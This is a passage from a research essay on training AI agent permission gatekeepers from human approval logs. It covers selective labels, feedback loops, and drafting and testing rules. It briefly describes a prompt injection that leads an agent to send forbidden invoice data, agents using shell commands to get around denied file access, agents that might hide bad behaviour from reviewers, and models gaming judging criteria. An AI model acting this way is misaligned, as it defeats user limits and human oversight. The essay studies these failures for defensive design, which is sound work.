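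The usual scoring method also makes it hard to tell how good these models are, because it counts an output as correct only if it matches the human version exactly. One system matched the reviewer's comment in fewer than 2% of its test cases. Tufano and colleagues therefore read samples by hand and accepted comments that asked for the same change in different words. They found that the systems could handle many kinds of change but consistently failed at some, especially complex changes involving several parts of a program.

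They also tested ChatGPT, which was competitive at making requested changes but struggled to comment as a human reviewer would. Current models are much stronger, so this is little evidence of what AI can do today. Still, predicting a particular reviewer's comment is different from finding what is wrong with the code, since two good reviewers may object to different things.

One response to noisy comments is to clean them. CuRev, from 2025, is a curated version of a large public dataset of code reviews in which a language model rewrote the comments to be clearer and more concise. Models trained on the curated comments wrote more accurate comments, and the rewritten comments also led to more accurate changes to the code.

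Rewriting works when a comment contains the point but expresses it badly. For example, "This will break, see above" may refer to something the language model can find in the code. Rewriting approval rationales is riskier. A model asked to improve "looks fine" could write a fluent paragraph about replaceable build files, and the log would then contain a detailed reason that no reviewer had. A developer who cleans a log this way should let the model remove or reorganise information but never add any.

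Cleaning also can't add context that is missing from the dataset. Tufano and colleagues attribute the failures on complex changes to the systems' limited input, usually a single function or one edited section of a file. Even a perfect comment about a conflict with another file would be hard for a model to interpret without access to that file.

### What carries over to agent approvals

A company could copy the way Slight and colleagues tested override reasons. They set a condition for each common reason and checked in the patient's record whether it had been met. The last column of the table lists possible similar conditions for a deletion.

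| Override reason | Condition in the medical study | Possible condition for a deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Will monitor as recommended" | The clinician ordered the right test in time, such as within two weeks for the heart drug digoxin | Someone checked the server within an hour |
| "Patient has already tolerated combination" | The patient had taken the newer drug long enough for it to build up in the body | Someone deleted the same kind of files at least one release ago, and nobody needed them back |
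| "No reasonable alternatives" | No safer drug of the same type was available, or the clinician took suitable precautions | No other disposable files would have freed enough space |

Entries that pass could go into the training data with more confidence, but those that fail may be more valuable because they give the gatekeeper examples of plausible reasons that turned out to be false.

Agent systems also have a way to prevent broken promises that doctors mostly lack. Wright and colleagues recommend alerts that let the doctor order the necessary test from the same window, but only one of their ten sites had built any. Software that controls an agent can enforce a promised condition before the agent acts. If an engineer approved a deletion "after a backup", the software would hold the command until the backup finished. The log would then record a condition that was met, which is a much better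 training example for a gatekeeper than an approval based on a promise that may not have been kept.

The shingles system illustrates a risk of personalisation. A gatekeeper that learned to stop asking the engineers who always approve would show fewer prompts without making anyone safer. It would be better to use a reviewer's identity to decide how much to trust their past decisions than to predict their next one.

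Medicine has advantages that agent developers can't easily copy. The hospital group that Slight and colleagues studied maintained about 5,000 rules on drug interactions, which a committee reviewed. Drug interactions stay the same over time and in most patients, so experts can judge an old override from a reference book and the patient's record. Whether `rm -rf /srv/builds/archive` is safe depends on what the folder held when the command ran, and the command deletes that evidence.

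Attackers can also adapt to a gatekeeper, whereas drug combinations can't exploit a hospital's decision to stop warning about them. An attacker who learns that a gatekeeper accepts "old build files" as a reason has every incentive to use that phrase.

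## What does an approval log leave out?

An approval log would be incomplete even if every reviewer read carefully and wrote honest reasons. It wouldn't show how most decisions turned out, or everything the reviewers needed to know to make them. It would omit actions that never triggered an approval prompt. It would describe past agents and tools, whereas the gatekeeper has to judge future ones. Written reasons can fill only some of these gaps.

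### Outcomes

When a reviewer denies a deletion, nobody learns whether deleting the files would have done any harm. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, where the outcome is known only for cases that an earlier decision let through. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system therefore come from the decisions that people want to improve.

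Some of the best-known research on selective labels concerns bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law requires judges to consider only whether the defendant is likely to miss a court date. The court learns whether released defendants turn up, but it can't learn whether the jailed ones would have.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on bail decisions from New York City, where judges released about 74% of defendants. The model used age, the current charge and past criminal record to predict who would miss a court date. Comparing the model with the judges was harder than training it, because the records show whether released defendants missed a court date but not whether jailed defendants would have. When the model recommended releasing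 someone a judge had jailed, there was no outcome to check the recommendation against.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) proposes a method called contraction, which avoids guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. It starts with the people a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all on record. The model then "jails" the riskiest of them until the total share of defendants jailed matches a stricter judge's. If the two judges had similar cases, comparing missed court dates shows whether the model or the stricter judge was better at choosing whom to jail.

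Kleinberg and colleagues could make this kind of comparison because which judge hears a New York case depends largely on who is working that day. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed 13 more defendants in every 100 and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. If they had chosen the same number of extra defendants by the model's risk ranking, the reduction would have been 32.9%.

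Kleinberg and colleagues estimated what would happen if the model also released people by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the model could reduce missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people. The assumption fails if judges noticed warning signs that aren't in the records, but the results were similar even under fairly extreme assumptions about such signs.

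A company could use contraction if it assigned approval prompts at random to reviewers who differ in strictness. Usually, though, the developer who started the agent answers its prompts, so a reviewer who denies more may have riskier work rather than stricter standards. Contraction also tests only whether a gatekeeper would be right to block more than the lenient reviewers do, so it can't identify harmless actions that every reviewer blocks.

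Approval logs usually don't record the outcomes of approved actions. In this respect they are worse than bail records, which show whether a released defendant appeared in court. When an agent deletes a folder, there is no set date for finding out whether the folder mattered. Denials hide outcomes too, but only a few, because people approve nearly all permission prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In the reports that showed whether the user noticed the harm, 10% of users noticed only later and 8% never did. The true shares are probably higher, because people seldom report harm they haven't noticed. Even when harm is noticed later, someone still has to trace it to the approval that caused it, such as by connecting a customer's request for a missing installer in March to a six-second approval in January.

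Sometimes a developer can calculate only a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) takes this approach when the decision-maker saw more than the record contains. In a simple version, suppose reviewers approve 970 of 1,000 requests and deny 30, and five of the approved actions cause harm. The number of dangerous requests is then between 5 and 35, depending on how many of the denied requests would have caused harm. If nobody traced the harm from approved actions, the log alone would not support even that range.

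A rationale can fill part of this gap for denials. "This folder has the only copies of the installers" predicts what would have gone wrong, and a second person can check the claim because the folder is still there. But a prediction is weaker evidence than an observed outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to patients whose recovery nobody will ever observe, and evaluates those cases separately from the ones with known outcomes. A developer could likewise separate approval log entries with known outcomes from those with only predicted ones.

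*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests using experts' decisions in place of missing outcomes when the experts consistently agree because of their expertise. This might work for obvious cases such as wiping a disk. But *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found only moderate agreement among reviewers of 125 agent actions (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Reviewers can also agree on a mistake, as most players of Wauters's game did when they approved `npm run analyze`.

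Software can recover some of the missing outcomes. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system called CAPER, which saves a copy of the agent's working environment, runs the proposed command, and shows the approver what changed. If the approver blocks the command, CAPER restores the saved copy. The environment has no outgoing network access, so an attempt to send data fails, but the approver still sees where the data would have gone. A log from such a system could show what denied commands would have done. For the sample deletion, it could list every file in the archive, but not which ones a customer would want next year.

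### Context

Approvers also need this information before they decide. In 31 of the 290 reports, including one about `python3 setup.py`, the problem arose partly because the approval prompt didn't make the command's effects clear. These reports can't show how common such prompts are, because people don't report uneventful approvals.

Whether an action is acceptable sometimes depends on earlier steps, so even a complete description of its effects isn't always enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor.

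Suppose a user lets an agent read invoices, write files and email an auditor, but tells it to leave out certain data. Each step the agent takes is acceptable on its own, but together the steps send that data to the auditor. An attentive reviewer who sees only the last request might approve it and write, "The auditor is an approved recipient." That reason would be true, and it would be why the reviewer approved the request.

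The same log entry could come from a session in which `report.csv` contained only totals. A gatekeeper that sees only the entry has to average over everything that might have come before:

*p*(forbidden | entry) = Σ *p*(forbidden | entry, history) × *p*(history | entry)

If 5% of such files contain invoice rows, the gatekeeper's best estimate is that each request has a 5% chance of being forbidden. It can block them all, which stops 19 permitted emails for each forbidden one, or let them all through. Collecting more entries of the same kind wouldn't help.

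Hossain and colleagues tested how much context helps people. They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens and gave each person 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
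| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last two screens contained the same facts, and after adjustment the reorganised one did better by 7.9 percentage points. That difference could be due to chance, because the plausible range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Reorganising the facts didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, as reviewers approved 7 of 30 such actions with either screen.

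These rates probably wouldn't hold in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of the requests are unsafe. Still, the experiment shows that the screen affects the training data. Reviewers who saw the short description approved most of the unsafe actions, so a model that learned their majority decision would tend to approve them too, while a model trained on decisions from any of the other screens would tend to block them. A developer who combines logs from different versions of an approval screen should therefore record which version each reviewer saw.

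The gatekeeper also needs a history of the agent's session. Hossain and colleagues built an automated monitor that tracks which files an agent used to make other files. It caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 of 80 when the researchers removed its running record of the session.

A rationale can add context only if the reviewer has it. A reviewer can't write "this file contains invoice rows" if the screen doesn't show where the file came from. But reviewers often know what the user meant to allow, and could write, "Fine to send, as long as it contains only totals." *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested something similar by rerunning automated checkers on recorded requests, with a sentence added about what the user had authorised. This improved the checking, but the researchers derived the sentence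 from the correct answer, so the result shows what an ideal rationale could contribute, not a typical one.

More context doesn't always improve decisions. New York's judges could see things that weren't in the records, such as a defendant's manner and clothes. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. Releasing defendants in the order this model predicted gave much better results than the judges' own decisions, which suggests that the other influences on the judges mostly made their decisions worse. Written reasons from those judges might have added noise to the data.

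### Coverage

An approval log also contains nothing about actions that ran without a prompt. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 agent actions, only 720 needed permission. Some unprompted actions do harm. Users' decisions to let agents run without asking contributed to 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

The log can also make a failed denial look successful. In 77 of the reports, shell commands got around limits on the agent's built-in tools. For example, if a reviewer stops the agent from opening a password file with its file reader, the agent may be able to display the same file with `cat`, a command that prints text. If `cat` doesn't need approval, it will look in the log as if the reviewer protected the passwords, and a gatekeeper trained on the log will learn that denying the first request was enough.

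Many developers have no log to train on. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 63% of developers said they require approval or warnings before risky actions, but only 20% said they log or audit what their agents do. Even if every developer who logs or audits also requires approval or warnings, about two-thirds of those who require them would keep no such record. The sample wasn't representative, and some respondents may not have known that their software saves a history automatically.

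Existing logs probably overrepresent cautious people. In the same survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while the type of work explained only 2.1%. A developer who supervises an agent closely might contribute hundreds of entries a week, while a colleague who lets an agent run freely might contribute none, even though the less supervised agent has more opportunities to cause damage.

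Rationales add little information about actions that never triggered an approval request, because no one made a decision to explain. A broad reason such as "agents should never touch `/srv/releases`" could apply to those actions too, but it wouldn't show how often agents touch that folder. To find out, a company would have to record every action, mark which ones a person reviewed, and ask people to check a sample of the rest.

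### Change

An entry can also become wrong after someone writes it. Suppose the engineer was right in May that the company could regenerate everything in `/srv/builds/archive`, but in June a colleague moved the customer installers there. A gatekeeper that blocked the deletion in July would be correct, but a test based on the May entry would count its decision as an error.

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated a similar problem in software that screens cases for a lender. After the rules changed, an automatic test checked each proposed software update against past cases. When those cases kept their old labels, the test rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly right. When the simulation relabelled the cases under the new rule, the software recovered fully in most conditions. The simulation used no language models, and a person would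 still have to write the new rule correctly.

A good rationale can help most when a fact behind an approval later changes. If the May entry records that the customer installers are in `/srv/releases`, a developer can search for every approval that relied on this fact and review those approvals again when the installers move. A rationale like "Old build files, we can regenerate them" gives the developer much less to search for.

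An approval log doesn't cover tools that didn't exist when reviewers wrote their reasons. A company might have thousands of decisions about single commands and then switch to agents that write and run long scripts, or connect its agents to a payment system for the first time. The gatekeeper should escalate unfamiliar requests like these, but it may not classify them as unfamiliar if they resemble something in the log.

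Agents may also change in response to oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that an agent able to predict what people won't inspect could choose plans, explanations or timing that hide bad behaviour from them. Its later requests would then differ from the logged ones in ways that reviewers are likely to miss.

### When the gatekeeper shapes its own log

Once a company deploys a gatekeeper, people see only the actions it escalates. If the company then retrains the gatekeeper on their decisions, the contents of the new log depend on which actions the gatekeeper escalated.

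Suppose agents request 20 kinds of action, 100 times each per month, and each request has a 2% chance of being dangerous. At first, the gatekeeper escalates everything to reviewers, who never make a mistake. At the end of each month, the company retrains the gatekeeper, which then starts to approve any kind of action for which reviewers denied nothing that month. The chance that a kind has no dangerous requests in a month is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. On average, the monthly figures would change as follows.

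| Months since the start | Kinds still under review | Dangerous actions people see | Dangerous actions approved automatically |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 17 | 35 | 5 |
| 3 | 13 | 26 | 14 |
| 6 | 9 | 17 | 23 |
| 12 | 4 | 7 | 33 |

The agents are just as dangerous after a year as at the start, but monthly denials have fallen from 40 to 7, so a manager who looked only at the log might conclude that the agents had become much safer. Review of a kind of action stops after one month that happens to be clean, and it can't resume because nobody sees the later failures. A real company would probably require more than one clean month, which would slow this process but not reverse it.

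Akhtyamov's simulation produced a similar failure. People checked every case the software flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so they saw nearly all of its false alarms and few of the cases it missed. When the software accepted any update that reduced the visible errors, it often learned to flag less. In 49 of 90 runs, it missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. This never happened when Akhtyamov instead tested updates against fully labelled past cases. The visible errors did favour the right kind of change when the correct repair was to raise a threshold.

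A gatekeeper can also become too strict if it learns only from actions it allowed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example that can be adapted to lending. Applicants belong to two groups, one with 90% of the people, and everyone would repay. The model can treat the groups alike or favour the smaller one at the larger one's expense. Trained on everyone, it would treat them alike. But if it starts with even a slight preference for the smaller group, it lends only to that group, all the loans are repaid, and it learns to favour that group as strongly as it can. Because it never lends to the larger group, it gets no data showing that they would repay too. Similarly, a gatekeeper could block a harmless command indefinitely because it never gets data on what happens when the command runs.

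Valdrighi and colleagues propose a partial remedy. For each rejected case, the developer specifies a range for the probability of a good outcome, then trains the model to allow for the least favorable value in that range. This limits how far the model can be from the one that complete data would have produced, but the limit is useful only if the developer can justify a narrow range.

Better rationales wouldn't break either cycle, because people write them only for the actions they see. The gatekeeper has to show people some actions that it would normally handle alone. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar loop for saving computing power, in which a model that uses little compute decides what a more compute-intensive model should run and then learns from the results. The paper cautions that the first model's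 predictions can't replace exploration when that model is uncertain.

A gatekeeper could explore by sending people a random sample of the actions it would have approved. In the example with 20 kinds of action, suppose people check 5% of the automatic approvals, and finding one dangerous action puts that kind back under full review. In the long run, about 8 of the 20 kinds would be under review at any time. Checking 20% would raise this to about 14 but take more of the reviewers' limited attention. Exploring blocked actions is riskier, because the only way to see everything a blocked command would do is to run it. A company could do that safely in a disposable copy of the server, but not with a real payment.

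## Can logged reasons be turned into written rules instead?

A developer doesn't have to train a model on the log. The reasons in it could instead supply a draft policy, which people correct before a gatekeeper applies it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Group the entries whose reasons make the same point, such as all the deletions that reviewers approved because someone could recreate the files.
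2. Ask a language model to propose a rule for each group.
3. Apply the rule to decisions that the model hasn't seen, and list the cases where the two disagree.
4. Give the rule and the disagreements to an owner, someone responsible for the server, who accepts, amends or rejects it.

The last step is necessary even with good software. Researchers have drafted access rules from computer logs for more than a decade. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) cites earlier work concluding that no such method produces a fully accurate policy without human revision.

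### From one log entry to a rule

A model given the logged reason "Old build files, we can regenerate them" might propose the rule "Allow the agent to delete old build files." This rule is too broad because it omits the condition that makes the deletion safe, which is that the files can be regenerated. A gatekeeper could apply it to anything with an old date and "build" in its path, including installers that customers still use.

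The developer could go to the other extreme and allow only the exact command, `rm -rf /srv/builds/archive`. But this rule would still allow the deletion after a colleague had moved the installers into that folder, and it wouldn't cover other folders that are just as safe to delete. An owner who knows the server might write this instead:

> Allow the agent to delete a folder under `/srv/builds` if the build settings from before the session began list every file in it as output and the nightly job has recreated those files in the past week. Otherwise, ask the infrastructure team.

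The second sentence stops an agent from adding files to the build settings and then deleting them. The table compares the three rules.

| Rule | `archive` holds only build output | `archive` holds the only installers | `nightly` holds only build output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old build files | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| The exact command | Allows | Allows | Escalates |
| The owner's rule | Allows | Escalates | Allows |

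If reviewers approved every deletion in the log, the broad rule would match their decisions perfectly, and the owner's rule would look worse because it escalates some of them. *Generation, Not Selection* (2026) describes a language model that had this problem when it tried to recover nine known access rules from a log. In one run it got eight exactly right but replaced the ninth with a more general rule, because both rules fitted the same 54 permitted requests. The general rule then allowed a request it should have denied.

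A written reason could show a boundary that isn't clear from the decisions alone. If one approver had written that the customer installers were in `/srv/releases`, the model would have had grounds to propose an exception for installers before anyone denied a request to delete them.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

The best-known method for drafting rules from people's judgements starts from their choices alone. Some developers give a language model a written list of principles, called a constitution, and have it judge answers by them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this. It starts with people's choices between pairs of answers and looks for the constitution *c* that best reproduces them:

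maximise agreement(*P*, *M*(*c*)), with |*c*| ≤ *n*

*P* is the set of people's choices, *M*(*c*) is the set of choices a model makes when it follows *c*, and *n* is the largest number of principles allowed. A language model reads each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model applies these principles to the data, and the software counts how often each one gives the right answer, gives the wrong answer or doesn't apply. The software discards principles that don't help and ranks the rest by right answers minus wrong ones.

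The researchers tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons. Because GPT-4o already agreed with most of the human choices, the extracted principles didn't improve its agreement much. The researchers then reversed every choice to see whether the method could teach the model preferences opposite to its own. With principles drawn from 65 reversed comparisons, GPT-4o's agreement on 65 new ones rose from 27% to 66%. When they used 324 reversed comparisons to extract principles and the other 324 to test them, agreement rose from 34% to 61%.

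This is impressive for a short list of sentences, but the rules still got more than a third of the cases wrong, when guessing would get half wrong. The result also implies that, even when the method works as designed, a policy extracted from careless approvals might lead a capable gatekeeper to approve a dangerous command it would have blocked by its own judgement.

Testing the principles against the data mattered more than any other part of the method. Without testing and filtering, performance fell on all four datasets in the comparison, and on the reversed data the model did no better than chance. With an approval log, however, the default filter would discard principles that apply only to dangerous actions, because it drops any principle that applies to less than 10% of the cases and dangerous actions are much rarer than that.

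Lowering that limit wouldn't be enough. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, reviewers denied seven of the 50 dangerous ones and approved the rest. A rule that blocked exactly those 50 would match seven logged decisions and contradict 43, for a score of −36, so the software would discard it. The rule "approve everything" would score 9,400. The owner should therefore see rules about serious dangers even if they fail the test, along with the approvals that contradict them.

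Those contradictions could reveal lax practice, much as angry comments revealed broken medical alerts. Findeis and colleagues used their method to look for bad habits in about 13,000 choices. On two of the three datasets, people preferred the "overly lengthy" answer in about 57% of the cases where that principle applied. Few people would defend that as a standard. An approval log might similarly yield the rule "approve deletions that the agent describes as archived", which an owner would probably reject immediately.

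Findeis and colleagues caution that a principle can fit people's choices without being the reason for them, and that several lists of principles may fit equally well. Starting from written reasons would narrow the possibilities, although reviewers may have composed those reasons after deciding. EnGRICH comes closest to this approach. Its helper model learned to write checklists from people's critiques, but nobody edited the checklists before the judge used them.

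*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of drafting criteria for automated judges, including Inverse Constitutional AI. Five start from people's choices and one from a description of the task. None was best on every measure, and good agreement with people didn't guarantee resistance to cheating. In one test, a model wrote answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. With the team's own criteria, 46.4% of these attempts succeeded. Repairs such as adding exclusions and capping scores reduced that to 36.0%, with little effect on how well different judges agreed. A company could attack its draft rules in the same way, and might discover the trick with the build settings before an agent did.

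### Getting a model to follow the rules

Good rules can still leave the decision open. Suppose one rule allows deleting files that the server can recreate, and another blocks deleting files that existed before the session. Both apply to the sample command. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this matters by applying the same principles in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer, and in the other, each principle had one vote. The two methods gave the same answer only 73% of the time.

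Agreement also depends on the model. Different models that applied the same principle to the same case agreed 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for repeated runs of one model. A company that upgrades its gatekeeper's model could therefore change how its rules are applied without editing them. When the researchers rewrote weak principles using cases where they had failed, agreement between the two methods rose to 78%, but the language model's accuracy rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%, which could be chance. An explicit order of precedence, like auto mode's, removes some of this ambiguity.

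Some developers train models to apply a policy that someone else supplies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models, which anyone can download. Each takes a policy and a piece of text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Changing the policy doesn't require retraining the model, so an owner who learns that the installers have moved could correct the gatekeeper the same day.

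OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a strict test in which a model passes an item only if it gives the right verdict under every policy at once. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b passed 46.3% of items, and GPT-5, which is much larger, passed 43.2%. According to the report, the model's reasoning may not reflect the policy it received, so a gatekeeper that cites a rule hasn't necessarily followed it.

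These models are more than a year old, but the problem has persisted. In June, *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading language models and five specialised ones and found them far from reliable at applying supplied policies. They had particular trouble when one rule depended on another or the policy defined a new concept. Narrow rules tend to have both features, so the owner's rule may be harder for a model to apply than the broad one. Ordinary software could instead check most of the narrow rule's conditions by comparing the folder with the build settings and reading the date of the last nightly job.

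OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform a model that reads a policy. A large company's approval log might contain that many decisions, but their quality is doubtful.

Long policies are another difficulty, because most of their rules don't apply to a given action. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) organises policies as a tree that people can edit. Its model first finds the branch that applies, then judges the action against it. Review took 1.33 seconds per task, compared with 4.80 for a fine-tuned language model, and neither model let through a policy violation in that test.

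Commercial gatekeepers already accept custom rules. A company that uses Auto-review can write its own section of the policy, which takes precedence over an individual user's version. OpenAI advises users to copy the whole default policy before editing it, and to exempt narrow commands such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, rather than everything that starts with `python`. This advice limits which commands can run without review, but it can't make a rule depend on what a folder contains, which is what matters in the sample case.

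*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares five commercial agents, examined in May and June, with 21 research proposals. The commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that was hard to inspect or control. But they did let users change permissions later, which most of the research proposals don't cover. Rules written from a log would need to be revised in the same way.

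*Trident* (2026) proposes a sensible way to add rules. When a user approves an action, the approval covers only that exact action, once. If the user wants a lasting rule, a language model drafts one, and a separate program checks it against a basic policy that the user can't override. The rule takes effect only after the user confirms the checked draft. A similar system could keep a hurried approval from becoming permanent permission. *VEPA* (2026) also replays past cases to check that a new rule doesn't spoil decisions the system already gets right.

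### What happens when people write rules in advance

Drafting rules from a log is only worthwhile if standing rules work better than case-by-case approval, and in Yan's August 2026 study of 113 people, standing rules did worse. Before a simulated day began, 35 of the participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

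Their rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than having people approve or reject each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. The second gap may be due to chance, since it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Automated review also depended on people in this study, because the model escalated all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. If the model had blocked everything it escalated, it would have stopped all seven, but also three actions that the task required.

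The main weakness of the participants' rules was that most of them left the decision to a person. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 people chose it for all four of their rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions but also 11 that the task required.

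This is fairly strong evidence against expecting users to foresee their own policy, but weak evidence about rules drawn from logs. The participants weren't software professionals and had seen only two examples of each kind of action. They also had to give a single answer for a whole category, so they couldn't, for example, allow messages to an old contact but prohibit messages to strangers. A log would show which distinctions people make in practice. Yan suggested proposing a rule for a recipient after several approvals and asking the user to confirm it, but didn't test the idea.

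Yan's data also show how much a drafted rule can depend on how the logged decisions were collected. On five of the seven overreaching actions, the majority decision differed between people who approved every action individually and people who had standing rules. For example, 35% of the first group let the assistant read their bank transactions, compared with 65% of those asked in the second. A developer who turned majority decisions into rules would prohibit this access using the first group's log and allow it using the second's. Part of the gap may come from who was asked, but an owner reading the finished rule couldn't tell that the gap existed.

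People's decisions can also contradict what they say they want. Before the simulation, participants in the group with standing rules said the assistant should never take certain actions. They were later asked about 56 of those actions and approved 24. Showing an owner both the stated preference and the approvals would at least reveal the conflict.

Generalising from one decision is even riskier. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built six permission assistants and tested them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. No design was best in every situation. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule, and according to Yan, a rule that suited one case sometimes didn't suit a later one. Tests with simulated users can't show how often this would happen with real people. Still, a developer should probably wait for several similar entries, preferably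 from different reviewers and projects, before proposing a rule.

### What a written rule gains and loses

The main advantage of a written rule is that people who weren't involved in the original decisions can object to it. A colleague from the release team could read "Allow the agent to delete old build files" and point out that the archive contains customer installers. That colleague would have no reason to read thousands of log entries, and couldn't find the assumption that old build files are safe to delete in a trained model's weights. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) seeks the same advantage for ordinary computer systems by translating their logs into plain-language rules that managers can read.

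But a short rule can't preserve everything behind the decisions. Salerno and colleagues found that developers consider the task, the environment and whether they could undo the action, as well as the action itself. An engineer might refuse a routine deletion an hour before a product launch, and nobody would think to write a rule for that. Findeis and colleagues accept that a model trained directly on people's choices may be better when accuracy matters most.

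Turning a bad habit into a written rule can also make it worse. Even inattentive reviewers catch the occasional dangerous action, but if their habit became an "allow" rule, the gatekeeper would stop asking them and they would catch none. The owner's approval of the rule might also discourage others from questioning it. The owner may be no more careful than the reviewers, although reading 30 proposed rules is less tiring than answering 10,000 prompts.

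Written rules therefore suit common actions whose conditions software can check, such as deleting build output. The rules also need an explicit scope. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* reports that automated checkers in three widely used agents approved 54% to 93% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, including the deletion of another user's files. The owner's rule for `/srv/builds` should probably specify whose builds the agent may delete.

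Most access-control systems deny any request the rules don't cover. A gatekeeper could instead escalate the request to the engineer and note which condition failed, so that the engineer knows to check the folder for installers before answering.

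## How can one test whether a trained gatekeeper is reliable?

Agreement with the log is easy to measure, but the wrong gatekeepers score highest on it. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, reviewers approved 97% and stopped only seven of the 50 dangerous actions. Three hypothetical gatekeepers would score as follows against that log.

| Gatekeeper | Agreement with the log | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
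| Approves everything | 97.00% | 0% |
| Blocks exactly the 50 dangerous actions | 96.64% | 100% |
| Blocks only the 293 safe actions that reviewers denied | 99.93% | 0% |

The perfect gatekeeper comes last because reviewers approved 43 of the 50 actions it blocks. A sound test needs correct answers from outside the log and cases that a gatekeeper can't get right by a shortcut.

### Changing one fact at a time

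Agreement can mislead even when approvals don't dominate the data. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. A model had to choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students supplied the reference answers, which were split almost evenly between acting and asking for permission.

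Pochampally then wrote a three-line rule that checked mainly for risky words. It agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten language models tested. Pochampally had already seen the scenarios, so such a rule might not work elsewhere, but the result shows that a good score requires very little judgement.

The rule's weakness shows up in the benchmark's 48 matched pairs of scenarios, which differ in one feature. In one pair, the agent moves a thumbnail image to the Trash in one scenario and deletes it permanently in the other. The rule's decision changed in only nine pairs, while the models responded in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of the 48. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most often, yet its tendency to act didn't change in any of the 12 pairs that raised the cost of a mistake.

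The students agreed with each other only moderately, and 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way. The individual scores are therefore rough, but the method is well suited to testing a gatekeeper. For example, both versions of a pair could use the command `rm -rf /srv/builds/archive`, with the folder holding only build output in the first version and the only copies of the installers in the second. The gatekeeper would pass if it approved the first deletion and blocked or escalated the second. A gatekeeper that always approves or always blocks would fail every pair.

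*Shall We Approve?* used 102 pairs with the same request and command, which differed only in the code behind the command. One safety model blocked 8.8% of the dangerous commands and 8.8% of the harmless ones. The CAPER approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands when it couldn't see what a command had done in a trial run. When it could, it blocked 84.3% of the dangerous commands and 1.0% of the harmless ones.

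Pairs can also show whether a model recognises a famous accident instead of reading the evidence. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) includes scenarios based on public incidents, such as a benefits agency that issued debt notices using an unlawful calculation, and lookalikes in which signed checks had cleared the action. Across 30 model configurations, accuracy was 98.5% on the incidents and 63.8% on the lookalikes. But when the researchers replaced their own answers with the majority view of three other raters, the gap shrank to about four percentage points, so much of the original gap depended on who decided the correct answers.

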